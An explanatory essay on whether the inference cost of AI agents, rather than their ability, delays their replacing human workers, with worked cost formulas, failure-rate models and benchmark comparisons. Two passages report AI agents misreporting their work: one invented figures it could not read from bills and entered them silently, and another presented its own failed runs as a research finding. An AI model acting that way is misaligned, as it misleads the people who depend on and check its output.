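# Inference cost of human-equivalent AI labor as a brake on deployment

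## The argument that affordability, not ability, sets the date

Most forecasters of AI's effect on employment ask when a system will first be able to do a given kind of work. A smaller group of writers thinks the cost of inference, or running a trained AI model to produce output, will determine when AI broadly replaces workers. If the first capable systems need so much computing that a person is still cheaper, employers will keep hiring people until the price comes down.

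Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer made inference cost one of the hurdles in a 2023 forecast of transformative AI. The philosopher Toby Ord states the idea directly in his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* Ord suspects that the best results on AI tests come partly from increasing spending on computing. If so, models will be too expensive to use when they first reach a new level of ability, and their use will have to wait until the cost falls. He compares such results to Formula 1 cars, which show what engineers can build but are impractical for everyday driving.

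### Why every use of a model costs money

A developer pays for training once. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its behavior, until the model predicts text and solves problems well. Using the trained model is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and writes them one at a time. The provider's chips run another calculation through the parameters for each new token, so an answer twice as long ties up expensive hardware for roughly twice as long. By contrast, once a company has written a spreadsheet program, one more calculation costs almost nothing. *The price of AI is not the cost of AI* (Bellio, 2026), an article for IBM, describes inference as a recurring expense that comes with each request. In this respect, paying for AI work is more like paying wages than buying a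 machine.

Reasoning models and agents have increased the number of tokens that a task takes. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools, reading the results and deciding the next step. In Bellio's example, a coding assistant fixing one bug scans the code, checks documentation, writes a patch and runs a test. When the test fails, it fetches more material and tries again, often sending the same code through the model several times. The provider bills for all of this, though the developer sees only one task. The bill is also hard to predict. Estrada (2026) reported in *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills* that Lari Hämäläinen, a senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey, said the same task can cost up to 30 times more from one run to the next. Ord estimates that over seven years the number of tokens that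 models generate per task grew about 100,000-fold and the models themselves grew about 4,000-fold, though researchers also found large efficiencies in that time.

### List price, serving cost and total cost

People who disagree about "the cost of AI" are sometimes talking about different quantities.

The list price is what a provider publicly charges per token, before discounts. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, the standard version cost $60 per million output tokens, and models about as capable now cost a small fraction of that, according to Hämäläinen. This drop is in the fixed-capability price, the lowest price at which a buyer can get a given level of performance at a given date. It can fall while the price of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, stays the same or rises. List prices also go up. Bellio cites Google's schedule for Gemini 3.8 Flash, under which the output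 price rises from $3.75 to $7.50 per million tokens on January 1, 2027.

Serving cost, which is what the provider spends to run the model, can be higher or lower than the price. Hämäläinen said that vendors are keeping some of their efficiency gains as higher margins, which would put price above cost. Fortune (2026) reported the opposite worry about flat monthly subscriptions, that the fees may not cover the cost of serving heavy users. A low price may therefore be a temporary subsidy, while competitors may have plenty of room to undercut a high one.

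For the question of replacing workers, what counts is the buyer's total cost, which takes in failed attempts and the human time spent on checking. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, puts this into a formal rule. Take a task that a person does in one hour at wage *w*. The AI method needs *k*/*γ* units of computing, where *k* is the task's requirement, retries included, and *γ* is the efficiency of the AI. Computing costs *p* per unit, and a person spends *v* hours on review and correction. A firm uses AI when

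*pk*/*γ* + *wv* ≤ *w*

or, rearranged, when *k* is no larger than *γ*(1 − *v*)*w*/*p*. Dearer computing shrinks the set of tasks worth handing over, and more efficient AI enlarges it. The term (1 − *v*) is easy to overlook. As review time approaches the hour that the task would have taken anyway, the amount a firm can afford to spend on computing goes to zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise treats automation as having two hurdles, since execution has to be cheaper than labor and a person also has to be able to verify the output affordably. Computing may become abundant, but experts' time for checking stays scarce.

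### Cost ratio and cost parity

The cost ratio is inference spending on a task divided by what a person would be paid to do it. If a person would take four hours at $60 an hour, or $240, and a model run costs $24, the ratio is 0.1 and AI looks ten times cheaper.

Now suppose that only half of the runs produce acceptable work and that somebody spends half an hour, or $30, checking each one. A usable result takes two runs on average, so it costs two times $54, or $108. This is the cost per accepted result: all spending, failures and checking included, divided by the number of results good enough to use. AI still wins, but by a factor of about two instead of ten. (The sum is generous to the machine. It assumes that a second run has the same chance as the first, whereas a model that fails a task once may well fail it again.)

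Cost parity is the point at which an accepted result costs the same from AI as from a person. In the example, AI reaches parity when a run costs $90, a cost ratio of 0.375, so a ratio below 1 doesn't by itself mean AI is cheaper. If checking took two hours per run, it would use up the whole $240, and even a free model would save nothing.

Hämäläinen offers a similar rule of thumb. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the agent's work takes six minutes, an agent that succeeds more than 10% of the time can start to create value. The rule leaves out the price of running the agent. At $60 an hour, the six minutes of checking cost $6, and a run that cost another $6 would double the required success rate to 20%.

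### The four premises

With these terms the argument for a cost brake can be set out in steps.

1. The first AI systems able to do a given job will need a great deal of inference to do it.
2. That inference will cost more than the worker.
3. The gap will close slowly.
4. Most buyers will wait for it to close.

It follows from these four premises that AI will broadly replace human workers only well after it is able to do their work. The conclusion depends on all four, and the evidence relevant to each is quite different.

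For the first, the useful records are those of tokens and money spent per task, especially curves that plot a model's performance against spending on a run. These curves can show whether a new ability appears only in expensive runs.

The second calls for matched comparisons, in which a model and a paid person do the same task to the same standard. Company budgets are a poor substitute. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said computing costs his team far more than its employees do. This is little evidence of a cost ratio, because Catanzaro's team works on deep learning. Its computing budget also covers training and experiments, which require calculations that no number of extra employees could have done by hand.

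Price histories and the supply of chips both bear on the third premise. Published rates of price decline differ enough to change the conclusion. Fortune cited a forecast that inference on a model with a trillion parameters will become more than 90% cheaper over four years. An opinion column in the technology publication GeekWire estimated that the price per token has recently fallen about tenfold every year. A system that starts at ten times a worker's wage would match it in a little under four years at the first rate and in one year at the second. The column also says prices could stay up if companies rush to automate everything at once, because their demand would make computing more expensive, until at some point it is cheaper to pay a person. Its author thinks the fall in prices will overwhelm this effect.

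The fourth premise is about how firms behave, so the relevant evidence is who has bought AI labor and at what price. Its basic assumption, which the policy institute Brookings builds into its framework for comparing AI with labor, is that a firm will want to replace workers when an AI system can do the same task for less. Fortune reported that some firms now treat AI as a complement to their staff, at least until its costs settle. But a buyer may have good reasons to pay more than the wage. Bellio lists faster delivery, lower risk and capacity that the firm could not otherwise get. If enough buyers have such reasons, substitution starts before AI reaches cost parity with workers. After parity there is also an adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming worth buying and its wide use. Slow procurement and the work of fitting AI into a business are part of this lag, and a forecaster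 who counts them as part of the cost brake overstates its strength.

### Measuring ability by the length of the task

Claiming that affordability lags behind ability requires a measure of ability. The most widely used is the 50% time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. This differs from how long the model runs, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

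According to *METR Time Horizons*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, METR runs each model about eight times on every task in its collection and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recorded about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), put public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. If that tenfold yearly growth held, horizons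 would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour reading could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error matters more for the new tasks because their human times are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) noted in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for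 AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

The horizon leaves out what the model costs to run, which is the important gap for the cost argument. METR told Ord that its headline numbers are meant to show the best a model can do regardless of cost, so it keeps adding computing until performance stops improving. At $60 an hour, 27 hours of work is worth $1,620 in wages, but the horizon is the same whether the model used $16 or $16,000 of computing to do it.

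### The case that ability is what binds

The opposing view is that inference already costs a small fraction of the wages it would replace, so the date of deployment depends on what AI can do. Ord's figures partly support this, since each model he examined, at its most economical task length, cost well under the $120 an hour he uses for a software engineer. On this view, people still do most jobs because AI's work isn't good enough, and lower prices would not change that.

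Tests on real work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough, according to Faisal. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. According to Faisal's summary, the tasks that models could handle at an 80% success rate would take a human about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for matching models were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that difference may come from the extrapolation,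 because Naam derived the longer figures from a separate index of AI capability and not from METR's direct measurements, but a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone.

This evidence is strong against the idea that cost is the main thing holding AI back today, but weaker against Ord's argument, which concerns systems that do not exist yet. Inference is cheap on tasks that models already do well, but the first system able to do a whole job could still be expensive to run. The two views also overlap more than their supporters tend to admit, because for some work a firm can buy more ability by paying for longer reasoning, or for twenty attempts if it has a cheap way to pick out the good one. If no inference budget would produce acceptable work in a given job, the limit is ability, and cost is the limit only if some budget would be enough but the smallest such budget, including checking,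 exceeds the worker's wage.

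## How the bill for one piece of AI work adds up

Each step of an agent's loop adds to the bill, and providers charge for its tokens at three main rates. New input, such as instructions or a file that the agent has just opened, costs the ordinary input price. Re-read input, which the model already processed in an earlier step, costs much less if the provider has kept the results of that processing. Output costs the most. The cost of an attempt is the sum over its steps:

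attempt cost = Σ (new input × input price + re-read input × cached price + output × output price)

Smaller charges also add to the bill. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for the Claude models, includes $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 for each hour a hosted agent runs. It also lists a 50% discount on batches of work that can wait.

### Why agents read so much

A model retains nothing between calls, so the software around it sends the whole history again at every step: the instructions, the files, the results of commands and the model's own earlier output. This history is called the context. If it starts at *c* tokens and grows by *g* tokens a step, a run of *N* steps reads

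*Nc* + *gN*(*N* − 1)/2

tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, and in a long run it makes up most of the input.

In a hypothetical run of 60 steps, the context starts at 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, 1,000 of which the model writes. The hypothetical prices per million tokens are $5 for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. By the last step, the model is reading a context of 128,000 tokens. Because it rereads the whole context at every step, it reads 4.14 million tokens over the run.

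| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 128,000 | $0.64 | $0.64 |
| Re-read input | 4,012,000 | $20.06 | $2.01 |
| Output | 60,000 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Total | | $22.20 | $4.15 |

Caching cuts the bill by about four fifths, but part of the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. Doubling the run to 120 steps multiplies the cost by 3.6, to $80.40, without caching and by 2.9, to $11.86, with it.

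The discount exists because a model converts each token of its context into internal values, and a provider that stores these values doesn't have to compute them again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store context for five minutes, which would add 16 cents to the example. Reading it back normally costs a tenth of the input price, but less on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached reads. The same 60 steps would cost about $4.23 on it, almost the same as before, even though its input and output prices are 60% higher. Output would be the largest item.

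All of this depends on the cache working. In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that write training tasks for other models, one agent whose cache never engaged spent $746.55. By the paper's estimate, it would have spent $168.20 with a working cache.

### What real runs use

The worked example is close to what developers' agents do. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 people who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work between September 2025 and June 2026. In the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Context grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens in a typical step. The median step cost $0.07 at list prices, the same as the average step in the worked example.

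Re-reading made up 59.5% of the total cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. Output has a larger share in the worked example because its steps produce about twice as much output as the real average. New input's share was this high partly because caches expire while people think. Agents found 97.5% of their input in the cache when they continued straight from a tool result, but 84.4% when they resumed after a message from the user. Overall, providers had to reprocess 3.8 tokens because of expired caches for every token that was new.

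Costs varied widely between sessions. The average was $9.70 and the median was $0.61, while the most expensive 1% of sessions cost $178 or more each. The users were researchers building software systems, so these amounts may not carry over to office work. Nobody recorded whether the results were good.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a fix works. Spending more on a run did not reliably help. Success rose a little from the cheapest of the four runs to the next cheapest, then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files, which lengthened the context without much progress. The most expensive run typically cost only about twice as much as the cheapest one on the same problem,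 so the thirtyfold gap that Hämäläinen mentioned is an extreme.

Token use also varies widely between models. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, and Kimi-K2 had both the highest token use and the lowest success rate. A buyer who compares only prices per token could easily pick a model that costs more for the same work.

Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take a person were only weakly related to the number of tokens the models used on it. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to predict their own token use, the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model underestimated its use. But *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap trial run can help predict the cost of a new task, and that describing the task more carefully cuts token use substantially in some cases.

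### Failed attempts and human checking

The cost per accepted result adds failures and checking to the bill. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that probability, so

cost per accepted result = (attempt cost + human review) / success rate

Suppose the $4 run succeeds half the time, and a person paid $60 an hour spends 20 minutes reviewing each result, which adds $20. Each accepted result then costs ($4 + $20) / 0.5, or $48, of which only $8 is inference. Free tokens would lower the cost to $40, while raising the success rate to 80% would lower it to $30. Once review costs more than inference, a better model saves more than a cheaper one, and further drops in token prices soon have little effect on the total.

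The formula leaves out two things, and both make AI work more expensive. First, failed runs tend to use more tokens than successful ones. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the models used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models keep going because they can't reliably detect when they are unable to solve a problem. If a failed run in the example cost $6 instead of $4, an accepted result would cost $50.

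Differences in success rates between tasks are a larger problem. Suppose a firm's AI has a 90% success rate on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half. The easy tasks need 1.1 attempts on average and the hard ones need ten, so the overall mean is 5.6 attempts, compared with two if every task had a 50% success rate. At $24 an attempt, the mean cost is $133 instead of $48. Success rates vary a good deal between tasks in METR's data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao 2026) cites a finding by Fithian and a co-author that in 83% of cases a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed, against about 60% if the runs were independent. A sensible firm would give up on a task after one or two failed attempts and hand it to a person, so it would pay for those attempts on top of the person's wage.

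### Longer tasks and the constant failure rate

How does the success rate change as tasks get longer? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. Its 50% time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If *T* is the horizon and *t* the length of the task,

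success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

The chance of success halves with each additional horizon of task length, so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. In Ord's explanation, a long task is a series of many smaller ones, and the agent fails the whole task if it fails any of them and doesn't recover.

The expected number of attempts is 2^(*t*/*T*), which doubles with each added horizon, and each attempt also takes longer. A task of eight horizons needs 256 attempts on average, compared with two for a one-horizon task, and each attempt is about eight times as long. The longer task therefore uses about 1,000 times as much inference, even before the extra re-reading, while a person would charge eight times as much. That increase is too large for any plausible discount on tokens to offset, but a longer horizon would offset it.

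The model also predicts that an agent's time horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. Its 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. For METR's best reading, a 50% horizon of 27 hours, this means 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The model fit the 2025 data decently but not exactly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25 compared with the predicted 0.32.

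In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which adds a second number, *k*, to the formula:

success rate = 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

With *k* = 1 this is the constant-rate model. With *k* below 1 the risk of failure declines as the task goes on, so an agent that has got through the early part is more likely to finish. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6 and showed little change as models improved. For humans the figure was about 0.37. The difference this makes is large for long tasks:

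| Task length, in horizons | Success, constant rate | Attempts needed | Success, *k* = 0.6 | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 84% | 1.2 | 74% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6% | 16 | 20% | 4.9 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 256 | 9% | 11 |

If the Weibull curve is right, retrying a long task is expensive but not absurdly so. Short tasks come out worse, though, and Ord warns that estimates for very high reliability are guesswork. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and both fit the data about equally well.

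By Hämäläinen's rule of thumb, if checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the AI has to succeed more than 20% of the time to be worth using, even if inference is free. That limits tasks to 2.3 horizons at a constant failure rate and 4.1 horizons with *k* = 0.6.

Zhao argues that the apparent decline in risk may be an illusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. It would succeed on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that gave 72% at one hour would give under 4% at ten hours, so an analyst who pooled the tasks would conclude that the risk declines over time, although it doesn't decline on any of them. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that curves of the kind METR fits can't rule it out, however good the data.

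Repeated runs of the same task help because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. When Zhao used them, none of the main analyses gave clear evidence that the risk of failure declines during a task. For all five frontier models in METR's older data release, the estimates suggested that the risk rises. The newer release is less clear because the result disappears for tasks whose human times METR measured directly. The result also depends on assumptions that the data can't test, such as that longer tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones. A rising estimate could also mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time.

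This dispute affects the bill. In the example with two half-lives, the easier ten-hour tasks would need two attempts and the harder ones 1,024, although the overall 25% success rate suggests four for each. If the decline is real, a firm can get long tasks done by retrying them. If it comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, retrying works only for the easy ones and wastes money on the hard ones, so the firm does best to identify the hard ones early.

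### Checkpoints

In both models, a failure anywhere means starting over. But a programmer or an automatic test can often check the work at intermediate points, and then the agent only has to repeat the work done since the last check.

If each horizon of work costs $4 in inference and the failure rate is constant, the earlier eight-horizon task takes 256 attempts on average when done in one go, at $32 each, or about $8,200. Splitting the task into eight pieces and checking each one reduces this to an average of two attempts per piece, or $64 in total. Splitting is by far the most effective reply to the constant-rate argument, and it works even if Ord's first model is exactly right. Shorter runs also have shorter contexts, so the model re-reads less.

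If a person checks every attempt at every piece, at $20 per check, the eight pieces cost $48 each, or $384 in total. An automatic test that reliably caught failures would bring the total back down to $64 plus the cost of one human review at the end. Such tests are more common in software than in most other work. Some work is also hard to divide into pieces, because a flaw in an early decision only shows when the later parts are finished.

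### Parallel attempts and teams of agents

A buyer in a hurry can run several attempts at once. Four independent runs with a 50% success rate produce at least one good result 94% of the time. If a test identifies a good result and a person reviews only that one, an accepted result costs about $37 at the prices above. Running the attempts one after another with the same test would cost $28, so the extra speed costs $9. Without a test, a person may have to read all four results. On tasks that a model nearly always fails, extra runs raise the bill but rarely produce a good result.

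In a team, a lead agent divides the work among subagents. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of them, or even more than a thousand. A thousand runs like the one in the example would cost about $4,150, before counting the lead agent's own tokens. But a team can also cost less than a single agent. If ten subagents each did six of the 60 steps, each would keep a short context, and the total would fall from $4.15 to $2.85. If each subagent first had to read another 50,000 tokens to understand the project, the total would rise to $6.60. The lead agent then has to read the subagents' reports and combine their work. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of research on agent costs, treats needless messages between agents as a separate source of waste and describes a method that saves money by removing some of the communication links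 between them.

### The cost of a usable delivery in AutoDataBench

Luo and colleagues are among the few researchers who have counted the cost of failures. In their benchmark, an AI agent gets an existing task and a record of how the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted it, and must write a new task that would be useful for training that model. The new task is usable if it has none of eight serious defects, such as a checker that never checks the answer, and if the model solves it in one to four of six tries. Five agents each delivered 48 tasks, with 45 minutes for each task.

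Most deliveries failed because the new task was too easy or too hard. At September 2026 prices, inference cost $0.50 to $5.77 per attempt and $4.81 to $27.69 per usable delivery. These figures cover only the agent's own tokens and exclude the cost of checking, which involved trial runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and an AI judge that looked for defects. The last column below adds a hypothetical $20 of human review for every delivery.

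| Agent | Cost per attempt | Usable | Inference per usable delivery | With $20 review of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.50 | 10% | $4.81 | $197 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $1.53 | 15% | $10.49 | $148 |
| Kimi K3 | $2.23 | 19% | $11.88 | $119 |
| GLM-5.3 | $3.50 | 19% | $18.69 | $125 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.77 | 21% | $27.69 | $124 |
| Kimi K3, 180 minutes | $7.62 | 60% | $12.62 | $46 |

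Once the bill includes a person's time to read failed attempts, the agent with the cheapest tokens becomes the most expensive one. Given four times as long to work, Kimi K3 spent 3.4 times as much per attempt and produced about three times as many usable tasks, mainly because it could test its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty. Luo and colleagues conclude that a larger budget increases output but not efficiency. That is true for inference alone, where the cost per usable task hardly changed, but with human review included, the longer run would cut that cost by more than half.

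## What AI work costs beside human work

Few studies have priced a person and a model on the same task and judged both results by the same standard. In the ones that come close, inference costs a few percent of what a person would charge, but much of the AI's work isn't good enough to use.

### Agents and freelancers on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao et al., 2025) compared freelancers and AI agents on 16 computer tasks, including checking attendance data, modeling stock prices and designing a logo. The 48 freelancers, three per task, were hired through Upwork and charged an average of $24.79 per task. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $0.94 per task and one running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, or about 4% and 10% of what the freelancers charged.

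The AI averages include the many tasks that the agents failed. Programs checked the work at several points in each task, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent couldn't read the figures in pictures of bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. A reviewer who looked only at the spreadsheet would probably have accepted it. To catch the error, they would have had to go back to the bills, which is a large part of the original job.

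If the freelancers always succeeded and the Claude agent succeeded half the time, an accepted result from the agent would take $4.78 of inference, about a fifth of the human price. With $20 of checking per attempt, as in the earlier examples, it would cost $44.78, nearly twice the human price. The agent would be cheaper only if each check cost at most $10, which is ten minutes at $60 an hour. But an employer may well check a freelancer's work too. If that check also cost $20, the freelancer's result would cost $44.79, about the same as the agent's.

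The same experiment gives some indication of how long checking takes. Wang and colleagues let the freelancers use any software they liked, and about a quarter used AI. Those who used it for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. Those who handed it the whole task took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to verify and debug the results. But the paper's percentages imply that only about three people handed over the whole task, too few for a reliable estimate of the slowdown. The models are also well over a year old, and newer ones would fail less often.

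### Checking the work and redoing what fails

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison by OpenAI's researchers, uses 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on something an experienced professional had produced at work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. The researchers priced the human work by multiplying the estimated time by the median wage in the occupation, which probably undervalues experts who averaged 14 years of experience.

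Other experts compared the human and model work on a subset of 220 tasks without knowing which was which. They rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, as good as or better than the human expert's.

The naive cost comparison sets the model's bill against the expert's wages and assumes the expert can use every answer without reading it. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a more realistic procedure, in which the expert reviews the model's answer, tries the model again if the answer is unsatisfactory, and does the task without AI after *n* failures. They found potential savings under both comparisons, but only for OpenAI's own models, because they couldn't get cost estimates for the others, including the model that produced the best work.

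The size of the saving is easy to work out if tokens are free. Let *H* be the hours that the expert needs to do the task, *R* the hours to review one answer and *p* the chance that an answer is acceptable. If every try has the same chance, the expert spends on average

*R* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)/*p* + (1 − *p*)^*n* × *H*

hours. The first term is time spent reviewing and the second is time spent redoing the tasks on which every try failed. GDPval's graders needed over an hour for each comparison, so take *R* = 1, *H* = 7 and *p* = 0.476. With one try, the expert spends 4.7 hours instead of seven. With three, it is 2.8 hours.

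If instead a task that fails once always fails, three tries take 5.7 hours, which is longer than a single try. For tasks like METR's, where repeated runs mostly had the same outcome, the figure is probably nearer to 5.7 hours than to 2.8. The saving is between a fifth and three fifths of the expert's time, and cheaper tokens can't increase it because the calculation already treats them as free.

The estimate may undervalue the AI, because a model that loses to an expert may still have produced something usable. If two equally good experts competed in the same way and there were few ties, each would match or beat the other only slightly more than half the time, so 47.6% is close to human quality. The estimate also overvalues the AI in another respect, because GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs to know. In an office, somebody has to find that material and write it down, and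 Patwardhan and colleagues found that the model did worse with less context. Brand and Burnham (2026) make the same objection to several similar tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect higher scores to go with more useful AI, but consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

### Freelance projects with real prices

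Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used actual prices instead of estimating wages. They collected 240 projects for which the professional could report the time spent and the price. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, and they include video games, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. The projects took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Many of these prices are a few years old, so the same work would cost somewhat more today.

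An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, with better software around the model. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort.

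If the cost per run had stayed the same, this rise in the success rate alone would have cut inference spending per accepted project about 16-fold in 13 months. The newer runs may well cost more, which would offset some of the gain.

Mazeika and colleagues also defined a measure of savings that they call autoflation. Where *H* is the human price of a project and *A* is the cost of the cheapest AI agent that completed it,

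autoflation = 1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*

If no agent completed the project, *A* is infinite and the client pays the human price. The measure is useful because an agent gets no credit for failing cheaply. However, it leaves out what the client spent on failed runs and on identifying them.

A rough calculation can put them back. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task, and took 45 minutes, in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Suppose that a freelance project cost the same to attempt, which is probably too low for work that takes a person 29 hours. The cost ratio for the average project would be 0.04. Now suppose that a client tries the AI first, spends $20 checking its work and hires a freelancer for the 58.7% of projects that fail. The average cost is

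$26.54 + $20 + 0.587 × $632.60 = $418

or 66% of what the freelancer alone would charge. A run could cost up to $241 before the client would do better not to try AI at all.

Even that is optimistic, because agents have tended to succeed on cheaper projects. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value. If Fable 5.2's successes were also worth half the average, the client would pay 87% of the human price, and the most a run could usefully cost would drop to $111. The $20 may also be too low. The evaluators took 11.4 minutes each on average, but they had a finished human version to compare with, which a real client would not.

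The human wage matters as much as the AI's price. The projects paid about $22 an hour on average, so $26.54 would buy over an hour of a freelancer's time, but only 13 minutes of an engineer's at Ord's $120 an hour. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks. Their benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law. Experts in these fields are expensive, so tests that focus on these fields will tend to make AI look cheaper than it would across the whole economy.

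### Cheap work that nobody would accept

Epoch AI has held models to a stricter standard, whether it would accept the work from its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data center research and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

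*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with work that met on average 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it.

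If a model produces no accepted results, its cost per accepted result is undefined, however cheap its tokens are. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November at token prices a fifth below those of Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of Epoch's standard when Hong tested it that month.

A draft that meets 65% of the criteria can still save time if its mistakes are easy to find and fix. The test also understates how much AI does at Epoch, because its designers removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try and that Epoch now partly automates. If designers remove tasks once AI can do them, the score will always understate AI's performance on the whole job.

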